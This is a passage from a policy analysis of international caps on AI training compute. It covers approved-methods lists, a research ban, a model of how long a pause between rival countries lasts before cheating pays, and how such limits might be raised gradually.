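| Run-size limit and a fully effective research ban | 10^24 | 10^26 | 100 times |

With only a run-size limit, developers use new methods as they appear, so the public sees some of the progress during the cap. Under an approved-methods list, the public wouldn't see that progress if people kept doing research they couldn't use in larger legal runs. The MIRI draft combines the list with a research ban, so the middle row describes what would happen if the ban failed. The true jump would probably be smaller, because some methods tested only below 10^22 FLOP wouldn't work at 10^26.

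A fully effective ban leaves the jump at 100 times, but the first new model is far weaker than in the other two cases. To limit the contribution from hardware, the draft also restricts research on better chips and lets the governing council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

Even if the cap never officially ends, stored progress could make it harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. As compute grows, a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, so its rival has less time to respond. Cooperation lasts until the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs either country more than that country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, it lasts 18.9 months. Safety research that both countries match and verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8.

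The exact months come from one invented example, so they mean little. But better training methods should have the same effect as more chips, because both shorten the time a cheater needs. A facility that published such methods would make the agreement harder to sustain, while one that hosted verified safety research might help it last.

AI Impacts recommends planning for the end of a limit from the start, perhaps by raising it gradually. An agreement with an approved-methods list would need to approve new methods gradually too. If governments raised the limit tenfold and approved three years of new methods on the same day, a run at the new limit would perform like a run 270 times the old limit using the old methods.
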